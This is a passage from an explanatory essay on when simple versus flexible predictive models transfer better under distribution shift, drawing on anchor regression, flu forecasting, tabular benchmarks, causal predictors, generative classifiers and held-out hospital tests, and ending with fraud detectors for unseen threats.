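The formula covers both the scarcity claim and the change claim. If the environment doesn't change, A is 1, and the linear model predicts better only if its squared bias, ‖gₛ‖², is smaller than the gap in estimation error. This is the usual trade-off between bias and variance. If data are unlimited, the gap disappears and the comparison depends only on the transfer ratio.

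One simplifying assumption is that the flexible model's estimation errors are, on average, unrelated to the change in the remainder. Lin and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It fails for a regularised model, which systematically underestimates the remainder. If the remainder is also weaker in the target environment, this underestimate helps the flexible model, and the formula makes the model look worse than it is.

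### How an unrecorded factor can make the remainder unstable

Lin and colleagues offer one reason a remainder might change. An unrecorded factor U affects the outcome. A model can use only the recorded cues, so it learns the average value of U among cases with the same cue values. If the cues relate to U differently at another hospital, that average changes, even though U affects patients the same way everywhere.

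Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many more days its patients will stay (all the numbers here are invented). Severe illness adds five days on average, but the records don't show who is severely ill. They do show whether it is day or night and whether a doctor has ordered a particular blood test. At night, doctors order the test mainly for patients who are getting worse. During the day, they order it mainly for patients who are about to go home, so a patient without a daytime test is more likely to be severely ill. The share of severely ill patients is:

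| | Blood test | No blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 70% | 30% |
| Day | 30% | 70% |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither cue is informative by itself. Half of the night patients are severely ill, as are half of the day patients, and the same is true of patients with and without a test. A linear model therefore gives both cues a weight of zero and adds 2.5 days for everyone. A flexible model learns to add 3.5 days for two of the combinations and 1.5 for the other two, which is correct in this hospital.

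In a second hospital, a computer schedules most of the tests, and the shares are 55% and 45%. The correct additions there are 2.75 and 2.25 days, each a quarter of a day from the average, so A is 0.25. The flexible model still adds a full day more or less than the average. Its squared error from this pattern is 0.75², or 0.56, compared with 0.06 for the linear model. The missing record of severity would not have caused this problem if the second hospital had ordered tests the same way as the first.

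Measurement error may help explain why fine patterns would be less stable than coarse ones. Suppose a device measures a patient's true state imperfectly, and the true state and the reading are jointly normal with correlation r. The relation between the true state and the outcome can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree components that are uncorrelated with each other. Lin and colleagues note that the component of degree k is multiplied by rᵏ in the relation between the reading and the outcome.

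A less accurate device therefore weakens curves more than lines. If r is 0.9 in the training hospital and 0.6 in the target hospital, the straight-line component keeps 0.6/0.9 = 67% of its strength, the quadratic component 44% and the cubic one 30%. The threshold of 1/2 applies to each component separately, so a model should keep the line and drop the quadratic and cubic components. But if the target hospital has the better device, every component is stronger there, and leaving out the curve adds more error than it did in training.

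### Stable curves

The theorem doesn't imply that remainders are usually unstable, and Lin and colleagues say they don't claim this. In their counterexample, the average outcome given X is sin(X) in every environment. If X is spread evenly between −π and π, the best straight line has an average squared error of 0.196 before noise, about the same as the 0.2 in the table above. But here A is always 1, so with enough data a flexible model keeps its whole advantage wherever the analyst uses it.

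The argument is stronger in some fields than in others. In *Comment*, a reply to Hand, Friedman (2006) points out that the laws behind scientific and engineering data tend to be more stable than consumer behaviour. Hand took most of his examples from consumer credit. He agreed that the data for a zip code classifier are probably fairly static, and that a large reduction in its error rate would therefore be worth having.

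### Linear relations that change

A linear model can learn an unstable relation too. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give them to severely ill patients, so patients who receive them are more likely to die, but how much more likely depends on each hospital's treatment policy. If the cue is simply whether a patient received the drug, its relation to mortality is necessarily linear, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

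This objection weakens the claim that linear models are robust, but it doesn't change the comparison in the theorem. If the linear part changes by d between environments, the error of both models increases by ‖d‖². The linear model still does better than the flexible one when A is below 1/2, although both may be useless.

### A line that moves with the mix of cases

The theorem assumes that the cues have the same distribution in both environments. If they don't, the best line can change even if the relation between cues and outcome stays the same. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) illustrates this with an outcome that equals x² plus noise. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope is 1, and if it is spread evenly between −1 and 0, the slope is −1.

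A linear model fitted to cases between 0 and 1 would do very well on held-out cases from the same range, with an average squared error of 0.006 before noise. On cases between −1 and 0, its error would be 1.34. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes the general point that a linear model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range of cue values. A good fit in the training environment is therefore poor evidence that the model will fit elsewhere.

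Flexible models also have problems outside the training range, but they don't all fail in the same way. Londschien and colleagues note that a linear model continues along its line beyond that range, while an ensemble of trees predicts a constant value. With plenty of data between 0 and 1, the trees would predict about 0 for every negative x. Their average squared error there would be 0.2, far below the line's 1.34. So the simpler model can transfer worse under pure covariate shift.

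### Keeping part of the remainder

The theorem compares a model that keeps the entire remainder with one that keeps none of it. Friedman argues against Hand that modern methods can keep any amount in between, because regularisation controls how closely they fit the training data. If an analyst suspects a change, the solution is to regularise more heavily than usual.

Keeping part of the remainder can give a lower error than the linear model, but the possible improvement is small. Suppose a model predicts ℓ + c·gₛ, where c is the fraction of the remainder that it keeps. Its extra error compared with the linear model is (c² − 2cA)‖gₛ‖², which is lowest when c equals A. With A = 0.25, any c between 0 and 0.5 gives a lower error than the linear model. If ‖gₛ‖² is also 0.2, the best choice of c reduces the error by only 0.0125, whereas keeping the entire remainder increases it by 0.10.

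A is unknown, however, and analysts usually choose the amount of regularisation by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data at random. Since A is 1 within the training environment, this method favours keeping nearly everything that the data support. Friedman therefore warns that cross-validation regularises too little when the population changes. He adds that without knowing how the population will change, analysts have no reason to prefer one heavily regularised method to another.

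In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) accepted that heavier regularisation can help, but replied that an analyst who can't tell how much is needed has no reason to expect a modern method to do better than an old one whose form restricts it. He concluded that "simple is better" if the analyst is unaware of how a problem departs from the standard assumptions.

To justify dropping the remainder entirely, Hand needs some reason to think that A is close to zero or negative, such as experience with similar problems. Uncertainty about A is not enough. If every value of A between 0 and 1 is equally likely, keeping all of the remainder and keeping none of it have the same expected error, and keeping half lowers that error by 0.05 in the example. Estimation error gives the linear model an advantage over the full flexible model, but it doesn't make zero the best fraction to keep.

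### Flexible models trained on several environments

With data from more than one environment, an analyst can estimate which relationships hold across them. For example, in records from several hospitals, the combination of night and blood test might predict a long stay at one but hardly matter at the others. The analyst could then fit a flexible model that leaves out that interaction and keeps the curves that all the hospitals share.

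Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) formalized this idea in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. For every subset of the cues, their method tests whether the outcome has the same relation to those cues in all the training environments. It then keeps only the cues that belong to every subset that passes. The full set of the outcome's direct causes, with no other cues, should pass because changes elsewhere in the system don't affect how the outcome depends on them.

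The method requires environments that really differ, because otherwise too many subsets pass. It also assumes that the causes produce the outcome in the same way in every environment. Peters and colleagues deal mainly with cases where no hidden factor influences the outcome, which excludes the hospital example. Their main results concern linear models, but *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) uses neural networks to search for invariant relations.

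Anchor regression makes a less drastic choice. It penalises unstable relations instead of excluding them. When the environments are separate groups, such as hospitals, it chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × Σ nₑ × (average error in environment e)²,

where nₑ is the number of cases in environment e. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ puts a higher penalty on weights that predict too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

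Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, illustrate the method with a hidden factor H that raises both the cue X and the outcome Y. The effect of X on Y is exactly 1, and H has an additional effect of 2. In the two training environments, X is on average 1 unit below or above its overall mean. Ordinary regression estimates a slope of about 1.67, because it attributes part of H's effect to X. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives a slope of 1.29. If X then shifts in the target environment while everything else stays the same, the average squared errors are:

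| Shift in X | Ordinary regression (slope 1.67) | Anchor regression (1.29) | Causal effect (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

All three models are linear and use the same single cue, so simplicity does not explain the differences between them. The causal slope is completely stable under these shifts, but its predictions are worse than necessary when the change is small. Anchor regression has a somewhat higher error in the training environment but does best under a moderate shift.

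Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as the differences between the training environments, up to a size determined by γ. In the example, γ = 5 covers shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. In another example, where the hidden factor itself shifts, Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that even the true causal effect can be a bad choice for prediction.

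Londschien and colleagues extended the method to ensembles of trees, so that a flexible model can use the same penalty. This version lacks the guarantees of the linear one. In intensive-care data, it reduced squared error by about 1% to 3% for some hospital databases. The researchers also found γ hard to choose. When they left out one database at a time to imitate a new environment, they typically chose a value between 1 and 4, which they consider too small for the databases least like the training data. An analyst can use several environments to see which patterns have varied so far, but still has to guess how different the next one will be.

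### Tallying, classification and one-reason rules

Lin and colleagues state their result for linear models and squared error, but the algebra works for any family of predictors that is closed under addition and rescaling, as long as the remainder is defined as whatever that family can't represent. Equal weights with a common scale form such a family, so the theorem also applies to tallying when it predicts a number.

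In the earlier example with five uncorrelated cues, equal weights leave out the differences between the true weights, and the squared size of those differences is 0.10. If the differences shrink to less than half in the target environment, equal weights predict better than the exact training weights, even with unlimited data. If the order of the weights is reversed, A is −1, and the exact training weights have 0.30 more error than equal weights.

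Classification requires a different calculation. Suppose there are two categories, and a simple and a flexible classifier disagree on a share D of the target cases, so that exactly one of them is right on each of those cases. If the flexible classifier is right on a fraction q of them, its error rate exceeds the simple classifier's by D(1 − 2q). The simple classifier is therefore more accurate when q is below 1/2, which is again the threshold. This formula holds for any two classifiers, including fast-and-frugal trees. But q isn't the transfer ratio, and the two can favor different models.

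Suppose the task at the two hospitals is now to classify patients as severely ill or not, and a later review establishes the truth. The flexible classifier labels the 70% groups as severely ill and the 30% groups as not. In the second hospital, the true shares are 55% and 45%, so it is right in 55% of cases. A linear classifier cannot distinguish the groups and is right in 50%. The flexible classifier is more accurate, even though A is still 0.25. As Friedman says, a classifier only needs to identify the more likely category, so a pattern that has lost most of its strength can still be useful if its direction stays the same.

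This changes if a false alarm is, say, 1.5 times as bad as a miss, so that an alarm is worthwhile only if the chance of severe illness is above 60%. The flexible model still estimates 70% for two of the combinations and raises an alarm, but the true figure in the second hospital is 55%. The linear model estimates 50% for everyone and correctly raises no alarms. The strength of a pattern therefore matters as well as its direction when a detector has a strict threshold.

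Take The Best and other one-reason rules fit the premises least well. A linear model that drops the remainder is still the best linear approximation to the training environment. Take The Best also ignores information, but it decides entirely on the first cue that differs between the options, and the theorem does not show that this is the part both environments share. The rule still chooses correctly after any change in the weights that leaves every cue non-compensatory and in the same order. But if weights of 4, 2 and 1 change to 3, 2 and 2, it will choose wrongly whenever the first cue favors one option and the other two cues favor the other.

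Hoadley, quoted by Hand, advises modellers "don't make any variable dominant", because any variable's relationships may change in the future. Tallying follows this advice, but a one-reason rule makes its first cue dominant, so no other cue can correct the rule if that cue reverses.

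## Tests in which the period, place or population changed

Lin and colleagues' theorem gives the condition under which a simpler model transfers better, but only tests on data from another period, place or population can show how often real problems meet that condition. Researchers have run several such tests. They don't all define "robust" the same way, and which model does best can depend on the definition.

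### Three meanings of robustness

Suppose a hospital fits three models to its own patients and then tests them at two other hospitals, with these (invented) AUROCs:

| Model | Own hospital | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Regression | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Which model is most robust depends on what "robust" means. The tally has the smallest drop in performance from the training environment to the target. The network has the highest performance in the target, averaging 0.77 at the other two hospitals. The regression has the highest performance in the worst environment, with a lowest score of 0.74, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the other two models.

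A small drop in AUROC has little value by itself, because a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 everywhere, which never drops. The drop also depends on how hard the target cases are, since every model can improve if they are easier. The drop matters for planning, because a hospital that expects 0.90 and gets 0.70 will have made bad decisions about staff and follow-up tests. But the hospital could avoid that mistake by testing the network elsewhere before relying on it.

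Effective robustness measures how much better a model does in the target environment than its accuracy in the training environment predicts. Researchers plot target accuracy against training-environment accuracy for many ordinary models and fit a line through the points. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line. Suppose ordinary models with 85% accuracy in the training environment typically reach 75% in the target, and those with 90% reach 80%. A model that scores 85% in training and 79% in the target has four percentage points of effective robustness. A model that scores 90% and 80% has none, although it is more accurate in both environments.

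### Loans and intensive care

Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that flexible models do badly wherever the rules of a domain change over time. His own evidence comes from two sets of public records.

In the first test, Lukas trained six models on 75,088 loans that LendingClub, an American online lender, issued in 2011 and 2012. He then applied them, without refitting, to loans from 2013–2014 and 2015–2016. The simplest model was a logistic regression with eight cues chosen by experts, and the most complex was a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) adapted to tables. In its worst period, the regression had an AUROC of 0.674 and the transformer 0.671.

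A lead of 0.003 is negligible, but the regression's advantage is clearer in the last period. The transformer fell from 0.720 on the training loans to 0.681 on loans from 2015–2016. The regression improved by 0.020 over the same interval, so it scored at least 0.694. It therefore beat the transformer by all three meanings of robustness.

Lukas also tested gradient boosting, the method behind LightGBM, which was a stronger competitor than the transformer. Its AUROC fell by only 0.020 from training to the last period. He describes its training AUROC as similar to the transformer's. If that was about 0.72, gradient boosting reached about 0.70 in the last period, roughly the same as the simple regression.

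One of the eight cues was the interest rate on the loan. Lenders normally charge more when they expect a higher risk of default, so this cue probably contains LendingClub's own risk assessment, which the company could update every year. Although the regression's weights stayed fixed, this input may have adapted to the change.

The second test used MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital, with 68,546 stays in intensive care. Lukas fitted two models to predict which patients would die: a logistic regression with nine cues and a neural network with all the numerical cues in the records. The middle period covers the hospital's move to a new system of diagnosis codes.

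| Period | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

The network did better in both later periods, by 0.024 and 0.021. Lukas still counts the regression as the winner because its AUROC rose by 0.006 from the first period to the last, while the network's fell by 0.194.

That comparison depends on the network's starting AUROC of 0.954, which appears to have been measured on the patients used to train it. Lukas labels it "training AUROC" and reports no results for held-out patients from 2008–2014. If so, the fall of 0.194 combines overfitting with the effect of the change. If the network would have scored 0.78 on new patients from 2008–2014, overfitting would account for 0.174 of the fall and the change for only 0.020. If it would have scored 0.93, the change would account for 0.170.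 Testing the network on held-out patients from those years would have separated the two effects.

The problem hardly affects the regression, because a model with nine cues can't overfit tens of thousands of patients by much. Its two scores are therefore a fair measure of the change, and the network's may not be. The models also used different cues, so the test can't separate the effect of a simple form from the effect of choosing stable physiological measurements. (One of the nine cues was the length of the stay in intensive care, which nobody knows until the stay ends.)

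A hospital choosing between the two models for 2017–2019 would have done better with the network, at least for ranking patients by risk. Lukas recommends testing a simple and a complex model on shifted data and adopting the complex one only if it is significantly better there. The hospital would also choose the network under this rule, unless it required a lead of more than about 0.02.

### Thirteen domains out of fifteen

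Lukas also proposes an index, itself close to a tally, for deciding when to prefer a simple model. It gives one point for each of five warning signs: relationships that change over time, models that fail to transfer between institutions, little data relative to the complexity of the problem, unreliable outcome labels, and poor knowledge of causes. A score of three or more favours a simple model.

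Lukas applied the index to 15 domains from the published literature and reports that it identified the winning type of model in 13. It indicated simple models in ten domains, including sepsis, credit and recidivism, and he counts eight of those as wins for the simple model. It indicated complex models in the other five, including protein structure and board games, and complex models won in all five.

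The count uses the same definition of winning as the intensive-care result. In the ten unstable domains, a simple model can win because its score drops less, even if the complex model is more accurate in the target. On the target scores Lukas lists, the simple model is ahead in six of the ten domains, behind in three and level in one. The six include LendingClub, where its lead is 0.003.

The five stable domains add little, because Lukas includes them to check that the index gives sensible answers in cases such as Go, where neural networks were already known to do well, not to test a changed environment. Without them, the result is eight out of ten, and a fair coin would give a result at least that uneven 11% of the time. Six out of ten is close to what a coin would give on average.

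The index is also partly circular. A domain gets its first point if a model's AUROC falls by more than 0.05 within a few years, and its second if models fail to transfer between institutions. An analyst who can award these points has already seen much of what the index is supposed to predict.

Lukas, the paper's only author, writes that the scoring was independent and that discussion resolved any differences, but he names no second scorer. He also chose the domains, and he dismisses one of the two failures, about psychiatric patients, as a probable false positive. He doesn't hide any of this, and he calls the exercise exploratory and says that it doesn't validate the index.

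He claims that publication bias works against his conclusion, because researchers are more likely to publish tests on shifted data when a complex model does well. It is at least as plausible that they are more likely to publish when one does badly, since the failure of a widely used commercial model makes a good paper. The sepsis entry in his table is an example.

### Flu forecasts and fresh data

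Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested a rule for predicting what percentage of visits to American doctors in the current week were related to flu. The rule has no parameters to estimate. It repeats the latest official figure, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes on Friday for the week before.

Its competitor was Google Flu Trends. Google's engineers had searched 50 million queries for the ones that rose and fell with flu, and combined 45 variables into a linear model. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, and its estimates for the following season had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. In 2009 it missed the swine flu outbreak, which came in summer, a season with little flu in the training data. Google responded by increasing the number of variables to about 160. The new version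 overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. After two more updates, Google shut the service down in 2015.

From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The CDC later revises its figures, but a forecaster has only the first version. With the first-released figures, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42, so the rule kept most of its advantage.

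The rule received a new official figure every week, while Google's model relied on searches and was meant to give estimates before the official figures came out. A fairer comparison was with a regression on the same latest figure, whose two parameters Katsikopoulos and colleagues re-estimated every week. The regression did as well as the rule on the final figures and had a slightly smaller average error, 0.24, on the first-released ones. Estimating two parameters therefore did not make the predictions less accurate, so the rule's advantage over Google's model must have come from something other than avoiding estimation.

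Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the last-observation rule's success came from its adaptability. Suppose the share of flu visits jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. A model that still predicts 2% will be wrong by 3 points every week until someone updates it. The last-observation rule, which predicts the most recent value, will be wrong by 3 points only in the first week. A rule that always predicts the long-run average is just as simple, but it would never recover.

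The flu data support her. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a rule that uses the figure from the same time in the previous year as its prediction. This rule has no parameters either, but its average error was 0.73, almost twice that of Google Flu Trends.

Adapting quickly increases error when nothing is changing. If weekly figures vary randomly around a constant level, predicting last week's figure doubles the variance of the error compared with predicting the level itself, because last week's random deviation adds to this week's. Castle also points out that the rule can't keep up with exponential growth. If cases double every week, it will always predict half the true number. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* adds a second heuristic that accounts for the recent trend.

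Evidence from other forecasting problems is mixed too. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite Green and Armstrong's review of 97 comparisons, in which complex methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. They also report that the nine-month purchase rule had a lower error rate than a standard forecasting model at the clothing company (17% against 25%) and at an airline (23% against 27%), but tied with it at an online music shop. Castle replies that a highly complex method won the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest.

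So the flu study supports simple rules that use recent outcomes, which is different from leaving an unstable pattern out of a fixed model. A bank could use such a rule to detect fraud only if it knew by this week which of last week's transactions were fraudulent, and it often has to wait for customers to report them.

### Benchmarks for tabular data

The largest test on tabular data gives no evidence that special methods are needed to handle distribution shift, or that they help much. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes/no prediction tasks. For each task, they held back part of the population for testing. For example, they trained models to predict diabetes in some racial groups and voting in some regions of the United States, then tested them on other groups and regions. They kept only tasks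 on which the performance of well-tuned tree ensembles dropped by a statistically significant amount. The drops ranged from 1.25 percentage points for income to 34.49 for pupils' answers at schools not included in the training data.

Accuracy in the training environment and accuracy in the target had a correlation of 0.81. No method consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM in the target. Some methods designed for robustness had smaller drops in accuracy and would count as successes by that measure, but their drops were smaller only because they were less accurate in the training environment.

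The correlation of 0.81 is less informative than it looks because it pools all the tasks. Some tasks are easier than others in both environments, and this alone produces a correlation, even if, on any given task, the model that does better in the original environment does no better in the new one. The failure of the robust methods is stronger evidence because it concerns differences between models on the same tasks.

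Gardner and colleagues also found larger drops where the share of positive cases had changed more. Together with accuracy in the training environment, this change accounted for 99% of the variation in target accuracy. A change in the share of positive cases can alter accuracy by itself. If 10% of cases are positive in training and 40% in the target, the accuracy of a model that always answers "no" drops from 90% to 60%, even though the model uses no learned relationship that could have changed. Lukas's AUROCs don't have this weakness because they don't depend on how common positive cases are.

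The 19 methods were tree ensembles, neural networks and variants of neural networks with extra safeguards. They did not include a tally, a fast-and-frugal tree or even a logistic regression. The benchmark is therefore evidence against the idea that a flexible model needs special training to transfer well, but it does not show whether a simple rule would have done better or worse.

### Causes against all available cues

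Another way to simplify a model is to keep only the cues that influence the outcome, as Peters and colleagues' method aims to do. Consequences of the outcome are less reliable cues than its causes. For example, an insulin prescription is an excellent sign of diabetes, but it can stop being one if doctors change what they prescribe.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* For each task, they selected the cues that influence the outcome, and a wider set that also included cues that arguably do. They then trained the same learning methods on each selection and on all the cues. In every task, the models with all the cues were more accurate in both the training environment and the new one. They also report that the models with only causal cues didn't have a smaller drop in accuracy between the two environments.

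Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that search for causes automatically. These either failed to run or chose cues that did no better than the researchers' own selection. The results held up when they allowed for mistakes in deciding which cues were causal.

This is consistent with the theory. In the earlier example with a hidden factor, the causal slope beat ordinary regression only after a large shift. The shifts in the 16 tasks were apparently too small, or affected the other cues too little, for the causal models to do better. An expert who writes a simple rule from causes alone should expect it to be less accurate under shifts like these, in exchange for protection against larger ones.

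*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proves that a model with only direct causes has the best worst-case performance if the environments differ through interventions on the variables. In the paper's tests, however, a version with all the variables did even better than the causal one. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example with the opposite result, in which a model of lung cancer risk moves from an observational study to a clinical trial. The causally constrained model has a higher error in the observational study but a lower one in the trial. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows only that this can happen.

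### Classifiers that model the whole input

The most striking gains after a shift have come from generative classifiers, which learn more about the data than other classifiers do. Most modern classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate the chance of each category given the cues. A generative classifier instead learns what the cases in each category look like, calculates how likely each category would be to produce the new case, and uses Bayes' rule to choose between them. Naive Bayes is a very simple example. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built modern ones from the kinds of neural network that generate images and text.

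They expected these generative classifiers to transfer better because of how they learn. A discriminative network can stop learning once one cue separates most of the training cases. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for instance, very few men are blond, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can do well by recognising women. A generative network must account for the entire picture, including the hair.

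Li and colleagues tested the idea on five standard benchmarks. For Camelyon17, "after the shift" in the table means accuracy on images from a new hospital. For the other benchmarks, it means accuracy on the group of cases where the model does worst, such as blond men.

| Benchmark | Standard, before | Generative, before | Standard, after the shift | Generative, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
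| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better after the shift on all five datasets. Its margin over the best discriminative method was sometimes much smaller than its margin over the standard one. On CelebA, a network trained on a balanced sample reached 68.9%, half a point less than the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's advantage came with a loss of almost 11 points in ordinary accuracy, which would affect a website every day.

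By the stricter standard of effective robustness, Li and colleagues see an advantage for the generative models on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy. On the other two benchmarks, the generative models perform better than the discriminative ones but lie on the same line, so they are not unusually robust.

The reason for the advantage is open to dispute. Earlier studies found that large generative models cope well with distorted images, but Li and colleagues point out that those models may have benefited from extra training data or from the way image generators learn to remove noise. To exclude the first explanation, they trained all their models from scratch on the same data. The image classifiers still differed in architecture as well as in what they learned to predict, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of the generative approach.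 Li and colleagues ran further tests and attribute the gains to the generative classifiers having to model every feature. They also analysed a simplified case mathematically and found that either approach can perform better, depending on how strong the misleading cues are and how much noise the other features contain.

### Ensembles under covariate shift

Averaging many models is another way added complexity can help. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) lists studies of neural networks, loan losses and brain signals in which ensembles did better than single models after the mix of cases changed. In one of these studies, random forests lost less accuracy than single learners on a wide range of artificial-looking problems with two cues.

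They propose a theory of why this happens. A tree divides the possible cases into cells and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each cell. Under covariate shift, many target cases fall into regions where training cases were rare. Suppose a bank's customers start to shop late at night, and the cell for a new payment contains only four old payments. The average of four outcomes is very imprecise. Another tree with different boundaries would group the new payment with partly different neighbours, and 100 trees might draw on 40 old payments between them. If all 40 counted equally, the standard error would fall by a factor of √10, or about three.

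Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that a large enough ensemble of trees with randomly placed boundaries learns at the best possible rate under a class of severe covariate shifts, and that more severe shifts can require larger ensembles. Ordinary random forests use the outcomes to choose boundaries, so the proof doesn't cover the models that most analysts use.

Under pure covariate shift, the old payments still give the correct risk for each kind of payment, and the only difficulty is that they include too few of the kinds that have become more common. This is the scarcity problem confined to part of the data, and the ensemble reduces it by averaging. If night-time payments became riskier than before, the ensemble would average 40 outdated outcomes, which would make its risk estimate more precise but leave it too low.

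### Models that tie in training and diverge after a shift

Lukas counts underspecification as a sign of an unstable domain. A problem is underspecified if the training data can't determine which model in a Rashomon set to use, even though the models would behave differently in another environment.

Suppose a bank records three cues for each online payment: a new device, an unfamiliar network address and an unusual browser language. In last year's data the three cues always agree. Each catches 80% of the frauds and flags 1% of legitimate payments, so three models that each use a different cue will get the same score on every random split. If the bank then updates its app and every device looks new, the model that uses the device cue will flag every payment, while the other two will work as before.

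More payments from last year would not have helped, because the three cues agreed on all of them. 1R would choose a cue at random, with a one in three chance of picking the device. A neural network might rely on any of the cues, or on some mixture, depending on its random starting weights. A tally that raises an alarm when at least two cues point to one would be as accurate as before, because the device now always counts towards an alarm and the other two cues still agree. The tally would fail if two of the cues changed in this way.

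The one-cue rule and the tally are both simple, but they can perform very differently after the period, place or population changes. An analyst can also follow Hoadley's advice about dominant variables by using an ensemble or a heavily regularised regression.

### Holding out whole environments

The remedy is to test models on an environment that contributed no training data. An analyst with data from six hospitals can train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site. The six results show the average and worst performance in a new place. Also testing on randomly chosen held-out patients from the training hospitals lets the analyst separate overfitting from the effect of the move, which Lukas's intensive-care test could not do. With data from successive periods, the analyst has to train on earlier periods and test on later ones, because a deployed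 model never has data from the future.

In the example of the three online-payment cues, testing on data from after the app update would have exposed the faulty model immediately. But a held-out environment can reveal only failures caused by the changes it contains. All three models would have passed a test at a different bank that still used the old app.

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, found this problem in real patients. They used data from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan on patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at one hospital to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, then measured the average gap between predicted and actual risk at the others.

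Models trained on surgery-only patients at Johns Hopkins had an average gap below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. A researcher who had tested them only in Rotterdam and Yokohama might have declared them ready for use anywhere. Those two tests succeeded largely because the hospitals were similar to Johns Hopkins. About 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were alive without a recurrence after five years, compared with about 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz.

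These gaps are averages over a standard regression model for survival times, a single tree and a forest, so the failure in Graz wasn't limited to one type of model. The models may still have ranked patients well. A model can put patients in the right order while giving all of them a risk that is far too high. That error doesn't affect AUROC, but it matters to a doctor who has to decide whether a patient's risk justifies chemotherapy.

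The number of environments matters as well as the number of patients. Six hospitals provide only six tests of a move to a new place, even if each has a million patients. If an analyst tries 20 models and keeps the one that does best at one hospital, its score there is too optimistic, and an unbiased estimate requires a hospital that wasn't used to choose the model.

Bertsimas and colleagues also tried a simple rule for choosing among existing models, in which a hospital takes the model from the hospital whose recurrence rate is closest to its own. For surgery-only patients, this gave the smallest or second-smallest gap at every target hospital. To use the rule, a hospital must know its own five-year recurrence rate, which will describe patients operated on at least five years ago.

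## Detecting threats with no examples in the training data

An analyst can test a model at a new hospital using patients there whose outcomes are known. A bank has no such cases for a kind of fraud nobody has committed yet. It can still measure how often its detector raises false alarms, but not how often it would catch the new fraud.

### Why the data leave recall open

Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 legitimate payments and 100 stolen-card frauds. The false-positive rate depends only on legitimate payments, so the bank can estimate it well. If the true rate is 1%, an estimate from 10,000 payments will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of it. Recall on a new type of fraud depends on which combinations of cue values those frauds have, and neither set of records contains that information.

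The same fitted detector can have any recall from 0% to 100% on new frauds, depending on which combinations of cue values they have. It will catch all of them if they all have combinations it flags, and none if they all have combinations it doesn't. If the new frauds look exactly like legitimate payments, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will catch 1% of them.

Under ordinary distribution shift, old cases are often still a rough guide to new ones. With an unseen threat, two classifiers can agree on every recorded payment and disagree only about payments unlike any on record, so we can't use the records to tell which is right about those payments. Any belief about recall on the unseen threat has to rest on either an assumption that new threats resemble old ones or reasoning about what the threat involves.

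### Three kinds of detector

A known-threat detector flags cases that resemble past harm. An anomaly detector flags departures from what is normal, and when the training data define "normal", it is an out-of-distribution detector. A requirement detector looks for something that any attack of a given kind must do. Each can be a simple rule or a learned classifier, as these examples from the bank show:

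| Detector | Simple rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Known-threat | Block payments to accounts on a list of known fraudsters | A model fitted to last year's frauds |
| Anomaly | Flag payments over five times the customer's usual amount | A model of each customer's past payments that flags unlikely ones |
| Requirement | Hold every large payment to a new recipient | A model that recognises accounts that pass money on as soon as it arrives |

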